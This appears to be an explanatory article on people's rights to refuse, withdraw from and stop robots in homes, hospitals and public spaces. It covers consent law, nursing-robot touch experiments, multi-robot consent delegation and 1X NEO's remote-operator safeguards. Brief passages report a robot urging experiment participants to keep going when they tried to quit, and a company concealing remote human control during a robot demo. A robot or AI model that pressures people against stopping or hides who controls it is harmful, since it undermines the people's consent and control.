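# Consent, withdrawal and the power to stop: human control over robots in homes, workplaces and public spaces

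## The rights to refuse, withdraw from and stop a robot

Human control over robots covers people's powers to refuse, withdraw from and stop a robot near them. Engineers, lawyers and ethicists discuss these powers under several names, including human oversight, human autonomy and "human in the loop". The subject has grown as robots have moved out of fenced factory cells into kitchens, hospital wards and pavements, where many of the people near them neither bought nor asked for them.

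Suppose a household robot is clearing the table after its owner and a friend have had dinner. It reaches for a glass it cannot recognise, so an operator in another city looks through its camera and guides its arm. The guest dislikes having the arm near her face, and dislikes even more that a stranger can see her. The owner can switch the robot off. The operator can halt the arm but does not know that the guest objects. The guest can complain or go home. This example raises the questions of who may refuse the robot, who may withdraw from it and who may stop it.

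### The people around a robot

The machine in that dining room is an example of physical AI, meaning AI that senses its surroundings and acts on them through a machine such as a robot or a driverless car. The International Organization for Standardization defines a robot as a powered mechanism, programmable in two or more axes and with a degree of autonomy, that moves within its environment to perform intended tasks. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) points out that this definition excludes chatbots and voice assistants, which have no body, and 3D printers, which follow their instructions without responding to what is around them. It includes many robots that use no AI. Having a body changes what people can do about a machine. The roadmap notes that ending an interaction with a robot is harder than uninstalling an app, and that a robot still affects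 the space it stands in after someone has switched it off.

People have different roles around the same robot. The owner is the person or company that bought or leased it and decides where it works. The user is the person it serves, who is often not the owner, as when a patient uses a hospital's lifting robot. A supervisor watches the robot and can intervene, either on the spot or as a remote operator, who moves the robot directly from elsewhere or advises it when it needs help. A worker does a job beside the robot because an employer put it there. A bystander is someone the robot affects who doesn't own it, operate it or ask for its service. Bystanders include a dinner guest, and the people with pushchairs and unaccompanied children whom Araiza-Illan and colleagues imagine sharing a pavement with a pizza delivery robot.

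One person can hold several of these roles. A nurse, for example, may work next to the lifting robot and also supervise it. People can also have different interests in the same robot. A factory owner and an assembly worker may judge an industrial robot very differently, and so may the passenger of a driverless car and the pedestrian in front of it.

Most writing about control starts from the supervisor's position relative to the "loop" in which a machine senses, decides and acts. Suppose a hospital robot has to lift a patient from a bed into a wheelchair. With a human in the loop, the robot lifts the patient only after a nurse approves. With a human on the loop, the robot lifts the patient by itself while a nurse watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the robot's software chooses when to lift, and no person approves or watches the lift.

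The term "human in the loop" is used in different ways. *Outcome from Sub-Working Group 2* (CAHAI, 2021) takes it to mean that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of a system, and adds that this is often neither possible nor desirable. CAHAI was the ad hoc committee on AI of the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that works on human rights. A walking robot, for example, corrects its balance many times a second, and no nurse could approve each correction. Approval makes sense for a whole action, such as lifting a patient. The paper also describes a "human in command", who oversees the system's activity as a whole and can decide not to use it in a given situation.

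None of these arrangements gives the patient any control, because the human in the loop is the nurse. A patient who wants the lift to end has to rely on the nurse to notice and agree, unless the patient also has a stop button or a word that the robot obeys. The rights of the people whom a robot affects therefore need separate treatment from the duties of those who supervise it.

### Three rights in one sentence

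On 25 September 2021, a Chinese state body, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, published a text translated as *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). Under the heading of controllability and trustworthiness, the committee asked everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI to ensure that humans have the right to accept or reject AI services, to withdraw from interactions with AI at any time, and to terminate the operation of an AI system at any time. It added that AI must always remain under human control. The committee specified no method of enforcement and no penalty. It also did not specify which humans it meant, which is hard to decide when a robot's owner, a guest and a distant operator are all involved.

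The committee was writing about all kinds of AI. With a chatbot, the three rights are nearly the same, because a person who closes the window refuses the service, ends the conversation and stops the replies. With a robot, the rights are distinct, so each needs its own definition.

The right to refuse is a person's right to keep a robot from starting to serve, touch or record them. (The Chinese norms cover recording in a separate clause, on consent to the use of personal information.) The right to disengage, also called the right to withdraw, is the right to end an interaction with a robot at any time, without penalty. The right to stop is the right to halt the robot, whether or not the person was interacting with it.

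A pedestrian who meets a delivery robot can withdraw completely by stepping aside and walking on. But the robot keeps moving towards the next person, and she may have no way to stop it if there is no button within reach, no number to call and no spoken command that it recognises. She also could not refuse the encounter, because the robot's cameras had registered her before she saw it.

A person can have one of these rights and lack another. An employee on a packing line may be free to press an emergency stop button within reach, but unable to refuse to work near the robot without giving up the job. A patient being lifted by a robot could have refused beforehand and may be able to stop its arms now, but stopping them would leave her suspended. To withdraw, she needs the robot to keep moving until it has put her down. A dinner guest can refuse to let a robot take her plate but still be in full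 view of its camera.

Stopping a robot can also harm someone else. If the pedestrian manages to halt the delivery robot on the pavement, a person in a wheelchair may be unable to get around it. The remark by Araiza-Illan and colleagues about switched-off robots matters in practice here, because a right to stop a robot is worth little without some thought about where and how it comes to rest.

### From the clinic to the robot

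The rights to refuse and withdraw predate robots. A patient may decline a treatment, and a volunteer in a medical study may leave partway through without giving a reason or losing ordinary care. Research ethics has rested on voluntary consent since the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which judges drew up at the trial of Nazi doctors.

The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 protects private life, autonomy, the right to information and informed consent in biology and medicine, and places the welfare of the human being above the sole interest of society or science. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly later commissioned a study of robots and human rights from the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that researches the effects of technology on society. In that study, *Human rights in the robot age*, van Est and Gerritsen (2017) argued that bioethics had concentrated on technologies that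 work inside the body, while robots and sensors outside the body now raise many of the same questions. They recommended a new convention for robots and related technologies, modelled on Oviedo.

They also proposed two new rights, a right to meaningful human contact in settings such as child-rearing and the care of old people, and a right not to be measured, analysed or coached. They compared much everyday monitoring to an experiment in which people should be able to decide whether to take part. This comparison is helpful up to a point, but a medical study has a named investigator, a list of participants and a start date, whereas people near a robot crossing a station concourse are on no list and have no form to sign or researcher to tell that they are leaving.

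*Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*, which the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe adopted unanimously in April 2017, calls for guidelines on the need for every robot to remain under human control, so that people can always withdraw any power they give to a machine. It also calls for recognition of a right, in the care of elderly and disabled people, to choose contact with a human being over contact with a robot. This goes further than a right to refuse a care robot, which could leave a person with no care, because the person can expect a human to come instead.

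The Assembly can only make recommendations, and the governments responded coolly to this one. In its reply, also titled *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017), the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers broadly agreed with the Assembly, noted the proposed guidelines, and asked its human-rights steering committee to consider the concern about elderly people when it next reviewed an existing recommendation.

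Two months before the Assembly's vote, the European Parliament had passed its own resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Parliament asked the European Commission to propose EU legislation, mainly on liability, and attached a charter with a voluntary code for robotics engineers and model licences for designers and users. Under the code, engineers should obtain a person's informed consent "prior to any man-machine interaction". Under their licence, designers should include "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)".

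The rights to refuse, withdraw from and stop a robot are easily confused. Opting out means that one person leaves, while a kill switch stops the robot for everyone. Consent before any interaction is impossible on a street, because a robot has to sense pedestrians to avoid hitting them, well before anyone could ask their permission.

### Two kinds of autonomy

The word "autonomy" causes similar trouble because it means different things for people and machines. The European Parliament used it both ways in one document. The body of the resolution defines a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world, independently of external control or influence, and describes this autonomy as purely technological. The attached code defines autonomy as a person's capacity to make an informed and uncoerced decision about the terms of interaction with robots.

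Giving a robot more autonomy can leave a person with less. A lifting robot that needs no nurse can also start a lift that nobody asked for. But a robot's autonomy can also increase a person's. Members of the parliament noted that autonomous vehicles let people with reduced mobility take a fuller part in road transport. A blind passenger in a driverless car gives up control of the steering but gains control over where and when to travel. Readers therefore learn very little from hearing that a robot is "highly autonomous", or that a policy "protects autonomy", until they know whose autonomy is meant.

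A person can govern herself without approving every movement a robot makes. If she tells a robot to clear the table, the decision is hers, even if the robot chooses which plate to pick up first. Her self-government is undermined when she changes her mind and the robot carries on.

### Reasons for the rights, and the burden on others

Advocates offer several reasons for the three rights, and the reasons do not all support the same ones.

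Bodily integrity is the most direct basis for these rights. Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees respect for everyone's physical and mental integrity. *Robotic Technologies and Fundamental Rights* (Koops, Di Carlo and colleagues, 2013) concluded that robotics which affects a person's integrity requires that person's free and informed consent. The paper was concerned with prostheses connected to the nervous system and electrodes in the brain, but its argument extends naturally to a robot that washes or lifts someone. The argument supports a right to stop the robot as well as to refuse it, since a touch that was welcome at first can become unwanted. It applies much less to a pedestrian when a delivery robot passes a metre away.

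The argument from self-government applies more widely, since it is that people should decide for themselves what enters their homes, whom they deal with and who watches them. The political theorist Bhorat (2023) argues in *Automation Anxiety And a Right to Freedom from Automated Systems and AI* that three abilities deserve protection: to make one's own decisions, to work, and to know the source of what one reads and watches. In an earlier essay, *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, Bhorat argues that people learn to choose well by choosing, so a society that hands its decisions to machines will have citizens who are worse at making them. Bhorat mostly discusses automated decisions about matters such as welfare benefits, and the argument about practice applies only partly to robots. It applies to an old man whose robot decides when he gets up, but not to a shopper who walks past a floor-cleaning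 robot.

A further reason is protection from domination, which republican political philosophers define as living at the mercy of someone who could interfere at will, even if that person never does. The dinner guest is safe so long as her host is considerate and the operator careful, but she depends on their goodwill. Council of Europe texts contain parts of this idea. CAHAI quoted its own earlier study, according to which AI should not be used to "subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate or condition humans". The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe demanded that people be able to take back any power they give to a machine. A robot has no ambitions, so those who could dominate people through it are its owner, manufacturer and operator. If domination is the concern, a stop control that only the owner can use does nothing to address it.

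Some people want to use robots that others would refuse. Koops and colleagues pointed to two further articles of the EU Charter, on the right of elderly people to a life of dignity and independence and the right of disabled people to measures that secure their independence. They argued that both groups might have strong claims to use robots, and that governments might have a duty to foster the technology and help pay for it. Suppose two residents share a room in a care home. One uses a robot with cameras to get out of bed without waiting for staff, but the other wants no camera in the room. If the second resident has an absolute right to refuse, the first will have to wait for staff again.

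In 2017, members of the European Parliament said that human contact is fundamental to care and that replacing people with robots could dehumanise it. But they also expected robots to take over routine tasks and so leave carers more time for patients. If a patient refuses a robot and staff have to do those tasks instead, they have less time for other patients.

Government delegates raised a broader form of the objection when CAHAI discussed a draft right to choose not to interact with an AI system. Luxembourg's delegate said that if automatic word correction counts as AI, then some AI is acceptable without an opt-out, and that perhaps the right should vary with the risk. Russia's delegate found the draft too broad because the Council of Europe's existing texts referred to situations with a higher risk to human rights. Canada's delegate doubted that opting in or out would always be feasible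 and suggested safeguards instead, such as human review of decisions. Estonia's delegate rejected a general right to avoid all AI and also preferred human review.

The delegates' objections to a right to avoid all AI are sound. Human review, the remedy they preferred, is sensible for decisions on paper, such as refusing a loan. It does little for someone standing next to a robot arm, because the movement is over before anyone can review it.

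Defenders of the right have mostly narrowed it. Bhorat grants that freedom from automation sounds unrealistic, given what technology has done for health and wealth, and asks only that people have alternatives, or enough leverage to keep the abilities they value. For example, the South African retailer Pick n Pay tried out self-service tills in 2016 and dropped them soon after the country's largest union federation threatened a boycott. Bhorat says only that the country "perhaps" missed out, since such tills bring more theft and maintenance and shift work onto customers. The case illustrates both the right and the objection to it, because the cashiers had leverage but shoppers who would have liked the tills lost them.

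The Council of Europe's data-protection committee offered the CAHAI drafters a compromise in which a person could object at any time, on grounds relating to their own situation, unless a legitimate ground for using the system outweighed the objection. Canada's delegate thought this was too broad as well, partly because it did not make clear that each state would weigh the objection against the grounds for using the system.

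The burden on other people depends on which right is used. Disengaging rarely burdens anyone else, since a customer waiting for a pizza still gets it when a pedestrian walks away from the delivery robot. Stopping a robot interrupts everybody who relies on it for as long as the halt lasts, and it can be dangerous. The European Parliament warned that someone who hacks or switches off a device inside another person's body could endanger that person's life. Giving every passer-by the power to stop any robot at any moment would therefore go too far. Refusal by a bystander places the greatest burden on others, because the only way to honour it fully may be to keep the robot out of the place altogether.

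There is a good case for letting people decline a robot's touch and service for themselves, withdraw without penalty, and halt the robot when it endangers someone. A general right to live free of robots is much harder to defend. Someone whose refusal would take the robot away from others who need it should have to give a stronger reason than dislike.

### How many robots there are

The count is highest in homes. A sample of 238 suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, 37% more than the year before and most of them for domestic use, according to *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (September 2026) by the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. The figure is not projected to the whole industry, and it counts sales rather than robots in use.

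The International Federation of Robotics does count the industrial robots operating in factories. Its *World Robotics 2025 report* put the number at 4,664,000 in 2024, with more than two million of them in China. By September 2026, the page of the article *Boom dei robot di servizio per uso professionale* in the Italian trade publication Innovation Post gave a figure of five million. Western Europe had 267 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2024, or about one for every 37, according to the federation's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026).

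Outside manufacturing, sales of professional service robots reached almost 250,000 in 2025, including 117,500 robots that carry goods or do other logistics work. Hospitals and clinics bought 8,400 surgical robots. Humanoids taller than 140 centimetres are still rare, with about 7,000 sold, and the International Federation of Robotics notes that they often need a remote human operator. Its announcement gives no separate total for robots in streets and other public places. The nearest category is hospitality robots, mostly mobile guides, information points and telepresence machines, which rank second behind logistics robots.

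## What makes consent to a robot valid

The right to refuse a robot means little if every "yes" counts as consent. A patient who nods when offered a lifting robot has not really chosen it if she mistakes it for an ordinary hoist, or if the ward has nobody available to get her out of bed.

Informed consent is permission that meets four conditions. The person asking for permission must disclose the relevant facts, and the person giving it must understand them, have the capacity to decide and agree voluntarily.

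### Four conditions at the bedside

RIBA, a robot with human-like arms, transfers patients between beds and wheelchairs, and another robot, RoNa, can lift a patient weighing up to 227 kilograms, according to *Dual-arm Motion Generation for Repositioning Care based on Deep Predictive Learning* (2024). Suppose a hospital wants to use such a robot on a woman recovering from a hip operation.

Disclosure means telling her where the arms will go, what could go wrong, what the robot records, who else can see or control it, and what will happen if she changes her mind while it is lifting her. It also means telling her about the alternative, perhaps waiting half an hour for two nurses and a hoist. A busy nurse has an obvious reason not to mention that option. One source quoted in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a literature review, warns that the person explaining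 a robot can pass on what seems important and withhold the rest.

Understanding is harder to check. A patient who is told "The robot will help you up" may expect a steadying arm when the machine is about to take her whole weight. She needs to know what the robot will do to her body and how to make it stop, but not how its motors work. Watching it lift a member of staff would probably teach her more than a leaflet.

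Consent is not voluntary if somebody presses a patient to agree or if refusing would leave her stuck in bed. The review describes relatives who force a service robot on a patient with full capacity to decide. People disagree about milder pressure. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), researchers asked what a robot should do when a care-home resident refuses to go to therapy. Everyone agreed that the resident decides. Caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders wanted the robot to encourage the resident before accepting the refusal, but the residents as a group did not insist on this.

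Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. A patient may lack it in the morning, while still drowsy from the anaesthetic, and have it by the afternoon. Caregivers interviewed for *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) worried particularly about psychiatric patients, and one suggested asking a family member when a patient has dementia. A relative's signature cannot show whether the patient is frightened once the robot's arms are under her, so staff would still have to watch for signs of unwillingness.

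*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) adds that the person must pay adequate attention and must not be under the power of whoever asks. A patient woken at six may meet the four conditions and still not be paying adequate attention. The condition about power is too strict if taken literally, since almost every patient depends on the ward that asks for her consent. It is more useful as a reason to make refusal easy.

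### Why information may not be enough

Some researchers doubt that people can validly consent to certain robots, even after a full explanation. In *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues apply Canadian law and the ethics literature to social robots, which communicate through human-like or animal-like speech, faces and gestures. They identify two concerns, which they call congruence and human autonomy.

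Congruence has two parts. Design congruence is the match between a robot's appearance and its real capabilities, and perceptual congruence is the match between what the user believes about the interaction and what is technically happening. A mismatch in the design leads to false beliefs about the interaction. For example, a robot may close its eyes while a camera elsewhere on its body keeps recording. A person who relaxes because the eyes are closed has not consented to being recorded.

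The philosopher John Danaher thinks this kind of concealment is worse than a robot pretending to have an ability it lacks, because someone who wrongly thinks a robot is watching will merely be too careful. Berzuk and colleagues reply that pretended abilities also do harm, because people who overestimate a robot trust it too much. The lifting robot RIBA could cause this kind of harm. It looks like a large teddy bear, as Chen, King and colleagues (2013) note in *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context*, and a patient who assumes that such a machine can tell when she is in pain may wait for it to stop by itself.

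Even a well-informed person may not decide autonomously. Automation bias, the tendency to treat a computer's output as more reliable than human judgement, makes people defer to machines. Social trust makes them reluctant to disappoint a companion. Both can affect how people respond to a social robot, whereas only automation bias applies to an ordinary computer. In one experiment that Berzuk and colleagues cite, a robot urged people to continue a dull task whenever they tried to stop, and nearly half obeyed even though they knew they could quit.

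Their case study is NAO, a small humanoid robot that other researchers had tried with an autistic child. In a session of about 15 minutes, the child made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher in class. If a company sold this as a service, the parents would probably face a take-it-or-leave-it contract, and might sign because their child needed the help. The child might tell the robot secrets without realising that adults could hear them. A better explanation would help the parents much more than the child. The robot is meant to change how the child behaves, so its influence cannot simply be removed.

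Berzuk and colleagues therefore want designers to narrow the gap between what a robot can do and what people think it can do, and to avoid influencing people's decisions about whether to interact with it. They compare manufacturers to bar owners, who profit from drinking and so owe their customers a legal duty of care. They concede that every social robot involves some false impression. Their paper is theoretical. Its argument is strongest for robots that simulate feelings and applies much less to a lifting robot with bare metal arms, which may be a reason to build lifting robots that way.

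Lintvedt argues in *A Critical Analysis of Consent in Human–Robot Interaction* (2024) that valid consent to AI-driven robots may be impossible to obtain because their intentions and capabilities are hard to understand. This seems too pessimistic about consent to being lifted once by a robot, since patients validly consent to anaesthetics whose chemistry they cannot explain. The argument is more convincing for open-ended permission, such as agreeing to live with a robot whose abilities will change with each software update.

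### Touch and data need separate permission

Lintvedt also criticises researchers for treating consent mainly as a matter of information, when robots intrude on people physically as well. Consent to touch and presence lets the robot approach, hold or lift someone, while consent to data collection lets an organisation record and use information about her. The lifting robot needs both kinds of consent if, for example, its manufacturer wants to keep video of the lift to train later models, or if a remote operator can look through its camera, as happens with some household robots.

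Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main data law, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes". The data subject, the person the data are about, must signal agreement through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count, according to a summary by the European Data Protection Board, the EU body that issues guidance on the regulation (EDPB, 2026). A patient therefore does not consent to being recorded by lying still while a camera switches on.

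Under Article 7 of the GDPR, people may withdraw their consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. The EDPB gives the example of consent given with one click, which should be as easy to take back. By the same reasoning, a patient who told a nurse that a robot could record her should not have to write to the manufacturer to end the recording. Once she withdraws, the organisation must stop the processing she had consented to, but what it did before then remains lawful.

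A single tick-box cannot cover a patient's consent both to being lifted by a robot and to being recorded, partly because of the GDPR. When a written declaration also covers other matters, the GDPR requires the request for consent to data processing to be clearly distinguishable from them. And if the hospital refuses to lift the patient unless the manufacturer may keep the video, there is reason to doubt that she agreed to the video freely.

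Permission for a robot to lift a patient and permission to record her also end differently. The hospital can stop storing the recording when she withdraws consent to it, but if she withdraws consent to the lift, the robot may still need its camera to put her down safely. Switching off every sensor as soon as she objects to the video could hurt her. The hospital should therefore separate the sensing that the lift requires from any later use of the images, and ask for separate consent to that use.

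The GDPR does not settle whether the robot may touch her. As Haklidir (2026) points out in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, legislators wrote its consent rules for data processing, not for the physical actions of machines. It also allows some processing without consent, for instance to protect someone's vital interests. An organisation could therefore have the legal basis it needs to use the camera and still have no permission to lift her.

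### How consent makes exceptions to norms

People give most everyday permission without signing a form. A diner pushes her plate away and the waiter takes it. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, wanted robots to handle this kind of permission. Designers usually give a robot fixed preferences, such as approaching people from the front because studies show that people dislike being approached from behind. But hardly anyone would mind a robot coming from behind to push them out of the path of a car. On their account, consent explains when a robot may do what a norm would otherwise forbid.

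The categories come from the law of intentional torts, which covers deliberate civil wrongs such as battery and trespass. Consent can permit an act that would otherwise be such a wrong, as when one boxer punches another in a match.

Actual consent is a person's real willingness. It is express if a patient says "you can lift me now", and inferred if she is willing and shows it by holding out her arms. Consent is apparent when a person is not willing but the other party reasonably believes she is. Sarathy and colleagues give the example of a nurse who takes a patient's blood pressure without knowing that the patient hates physical contact. Consent is presumed when the actor knows the person has not agreed but reasonably believes she would if asked, as when someone pushes a child out of the way of traffic.

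Constructive consent, which is rare and controversial, overrides an actual objection because a reasonable person would have agreed. For example, a police officer makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident. Finally, consent can be reluctant. A taxi passenger says nothing when the driver takes a route that brings back a traumatic memory, but she closes her eyes. Her silence may be enough legally, but a considerate driver who noticed her reaction would offer another route.

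Apparent consent, where a person's behaviour reasonably looks like agreement, is the risky category for robots. It can excuse a nurse who misreads a patient, but it does not protect a patient who did not want to be touched. A robot that reads gestures will sometimes mistake a stretch for an invitation, and its manufacturer could then call the mistake reasonable. Requiring express consent before a robot lifts someone is safer, because a mistake could injure them.

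People can also give cues that withhold consent for now ("not yet"), revoke it, or attach a condition to it, which Sarathy and colleagues distinguish from simply granting or denying permission. The robot must work out which action each cue refers to, since a diner who says "not yet" to more wine has not said whether it may take her plate. It must also be able to suppress normally automatic behaviour, such as turning towards a face, as soon as consent changes.

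Some actions need no consent. A cleaner whom a patient has let into the room may throw away empty food containers without asking, but may not do the same with the get-well cards beside them. The difference depends on what the objects mean to the patient, which is hard to write as a rule. Sarathy and colleagues described what a robot would need to make such distinctions, but did not build such a robot.

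### An experiment with a nursing robot

An experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology, first presented in 2011, shows how much people's reaction to a touch depends on what they think it is for. Chen and colleagues put 56 students, one at a time, in a hospital bed beside Cody, a two-armed robot with a towel on its flat, hand-like end piece. Cody reached out, wiped the person's forearm 14 centimetres one way and back, and withdrew. Its target force was one to three newtons, about the weight of an apple or two, and a researcher stood ready to stop it.

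The robot's arm moved the same way for everyone. The researchers varied whether its voice suggested that the touch was for cleaning or comfort, and whether it spoke before or after the touch. This gave four groups of 14 people.

Ten of the 28 people who heard the comforting words agreed that they would have preferred no touch, compared with one of the 28 in the cleaning groups. On a seven-point scale, people rated the cleaning touch as more necessary (4.8) than the comforting one (2.9). In a later study by Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo (2022), *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver*, 163 people watched videos of robots with a patient. Those who saw the robot touch him rated the touch as more appropriate when the robot was taking his temperature (7.3 out of nine) than when it was comforting him (4.5). The viewers were not touched themselves, but their ratings are consistent with the earlier result.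 Consent to a touch is thus partly consent to its purpose, so a patient who lets a robot wash her arm has not also agreed to a reassuring pat.

The researchers had expected a spoken warning to help, but people who heard the voice first reported more arousal and less positive feeling, and were more inclined to wish that the robot had not touched them. Only the difference in arousal remained statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Skin sensors suggested that the robot's first action raised arousal by a similar amount whether it was speaking or reaching. Three people who heard the voice first wrote that it startled them, while eleven who did not hear it first said that they would have liked some warning. Chen herself called the results "generally inconclusive" in *How Do People Respond to Being Touched by a Robot?*, a 2011 Georgia Tech news release.

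The experiment compared speech before contact with speech after it. It did not test a request for consent, so it does not show that robots should touch people unannounced. In the comfort condition, the "warning" was a reassurance that everything would be all right and that the person was doing well, with no mention of touch. In the cleaning condition, the voice announced the touch but asked nothing and left no pause for an answer.

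The participants' consent was also incomplete. They had signed a form and heard about the risk of undesirable contact with the robot, but did not know that it would deliberately touch them. All 56 accepted a second touch, though on average they felt less positive after it. They were mostly engineering students who had volunteered to meet a robot, so their willingness is weak evidence that frail patients who need washing would accept a robot's touch.

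### When one robot passes a task to another

Cody worked alone, but when several robots share the work, the machine that touches a patient may not be the one she agreed to. Haklidir calls this problem consent chain degradation, meaning that consent becomes less specific, less valid and less suited to the circumstances as one machine delegates a task to the next.

Haklidir gives four reasons why this matters for robots. Many physical actions cannot be undone. The person may change her mind between giving consent and the robot's action. The conditions and preferences that came with the original consent do not reach robots further down the chain. And everyday permission is vague, so each robot may interpret it reasonably while the chain as a whole does something the person never meant to allow.

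In the worked example, a patient agrees that a nurse robot may help with her "daily care". The nurse robot passes the delivery of her medicine to a pharmacy robot, which passes the task of giving it to her to a bedside robot. Three hours have gone by. Haklidir proposes that the system calculate a score before the bedside robot acts:

Γ = α × irreversibility + β × time + γ × chain length + λ × ambiguity

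Each quantity runs from 0 to 1, and the four weights (α, β, γ and λ) add up to 1. Time is a fraction of the longest period consent stays valid (eight hours in this example), and chain length is a fraction of the longest chain allowed (five here). If the score exceeds a threshold (0.45 here), the system must ask the patient again or bring in a human. The table compares giving her the medicine with moving her pillow.

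| | Weight | Giving medicine | Moving a pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Time since consent | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Chain length | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ambiguity of the consent | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Score | | 0.495 | 0.215 |

The robot may therefore move the pillow but has to ask about the medicine. The margin is narrow: if only one hour had passed, the medicine would have scored 0.445, and the score alone would have let the robot go ahead. Haklidir accepts that the weights and the threshold still need calibrating in practice.

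Two other safeguards do not depend on the score. One is a structured record of who consented, to which actions, where, for how long, with what exceptions, and whether a robot may pass the permission on, which it may not do by default. In the example, this record would also show that the patient had never authorised anyone to give her medicine. The other is a rule that irreversible actions always need fresh consent from a human. Haklidir counts surgical cuts, throwing away belongings and physical contact with a vulnerable person as irreversible, so a robot would have to ask a frail patient before every lift.

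The scheme is still only a proposal, and Haklidir acknowledges that it cannot detect when someone agreed under pressure and does not yet cover withdrawal. For withdrawal to work, a patient's "stop" would have to reach every robot in the chain in time, and engineers have not solved that problem. Until they do, it seems wise to let the patient give that order directly to whichever robot is touching her.

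### How often a robot should ask

A robot can rely on implied consent, which it infers from what a person does, or on standing consent, which the person gives once for a kind of action over a period, such as a lift every morning this week. It can also ask for consent to each action. Asking each time best respects a change of mind, and it seems to be the safest policy.

One objection to frequent consent requests is that people stop considering them. This already happens on websites. European guidelines on consent warn of "click fatigue", in which users no longer read the requests, as Global Compliance News reported in *EDPB publishes updated guidelines on consent under the GDPR* (2020). Haklidir expects people to respond the same way to robots that ask too often. A patient who says yes forty times a day may agree to a lift she would have refused if she had considered it.

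The usual reply is to grade requests by risk, so the robot asks before lifting someone but not before moving a pillow. People seem to want something similar. Participants in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a design study of robotic furniture for older people's homes, often wanted the furniture to ask before it moved or closed a drawer. But they welcomed unprompted help when their hands were full, or with routine tasks such as taking medication.

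A robot can also learn preferences instead of asking about them. The system in *PrioriTouch* (2025) adapts to how much contact a person will accept, using feedback the person gives when the robot presses harder than a set limit. Its developers tried it with eight people in a simulated bed bath. The robot needs to ask fewer questions, but it can learn from an unwelcome pressure only after the person has felt it. That may be acceptable when the robot is washing someone who has agreed to the bath, but it would not be when the robot is lifting someone.

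Grading has a weakness because engineers tend to measure risk by force and injury, and people may care about other things. Cody's touch was gentle and harmless, but more than a third of those who took it as comfort would have preferred not to be touched. A grading scheme should therefore count the intimacy and purpose of a touch as well as its danger. Chinese regulators have drafted a rule specifically on intimate contact.

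Haklidir suggests that thresholds could also adapt to each person's behaviour. But a patient who has stopped listening might quickly approve a run of requests, and the system could treat this as a sign of trust and ask less often.

The woman with the new hip could reasonably give standing consent to the robot's use during her stay, with the robot asking a short question before each lift but not before each movement within it. The robot should wait for a clear answer and treat silence as a no. If anything she agreed to has changed, such as who can see through the camera, staff should explain the change and ask her again before the next lift.

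## Consent inside the home

Private homes have no equivalent of the hospital staff who can explain a robot to a patient and ask for her consent again when something changes. One person usually orders the robot, sets it up and responds to its prompts, and everyone else who lives there or visits has to rely on that person to ask for their consent.

NEO, a humanoid from the American company 1X, has the most detailed public arrangements for consent of any home robot. It is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body. 1X began taking orders on 28 October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), described a machine that folds laundry, tidies shelves and opens the door to guests. A person can remotely guide NEO through chores it has not learned.

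### Orders and deliveries

1X (2026) announced on 30 April 2026 that customers had reserved more than 10,000 NEOs in five days. Its factory in Hayward, California, began full-scale production the same day. A reservation requires only a refundable $200 deposit. 1X was sending the new robots to its own laboratory and to internal home testing, and planned to begin shipping to customers later in 2026.

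OODA Loop's *1X NEO* gives the end of 2026 as the target for the first private customers in the United States. Dar Sleeper, 1X's head of product and design, also told Koetsier in *Neo humanoid robot* that he expected shipping to start by the end of the year. None of these accounts confirms a delivery to a paying customer. The safeguards described below are mostly promises and have had little use outside the homes of 1X's own staff.

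### A remote session, step by step

When NEO cannot do a chore alone, the owner lists it in an app and picks a time for a remote operator to do it (Fortune, 2025). 1X calls this operator an Expert. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that the operator is a 1X employee in the United States and can connect only if the owner allows it when the session is due, with a spoken command or on a phone.

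The operator then puts on a virtual-reality headset, sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head and moves the robot's body. Light rings on the sides of NEO's head change colour while the operator is connected. 1X promises to blur people in the operator's view, and the owner can mark no-go zones, such as a bedroom or bathroom, that the robot will not enter. According to *1X’s NEO Home Robot Launches*, an AiNews article that the site's chief marketing officer wrote with help from ChatGPT, the owner must actively consent to each session and can end it at any moment.

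This is more candid than what some other companies have done. When Tesla's Optimus robots poured drinks for guests in October 2024, people remotely controlled part of what they did, and Elon Musk did not mention it on stage. An appointment also gives the owner time to warn everyone else in the home, which the owner would not have if the robot summoned help whenever it got stuck.

The later steps are weaker. If NEO accepts a spoken approval from anyone in the room, a child could admit the operator. If it accepts only the owner's voice, a partner at home alone with the robot can neither approve nor refuse. The light rings also show the battery level and whether the robot is paying attention, according to 1X's order page, *NEO*, so a visitor who sees them change colour has no reason to think that a remote operator has connected. IAPP's *Privacy in the age of robotics* warns that people facing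 a robot may not know whether a remote operator or the built-in AI is controlling it, or how much choice they have. A spoken announcement ("Someone from 1X can now see this room") would tell them more than a coloured ring.

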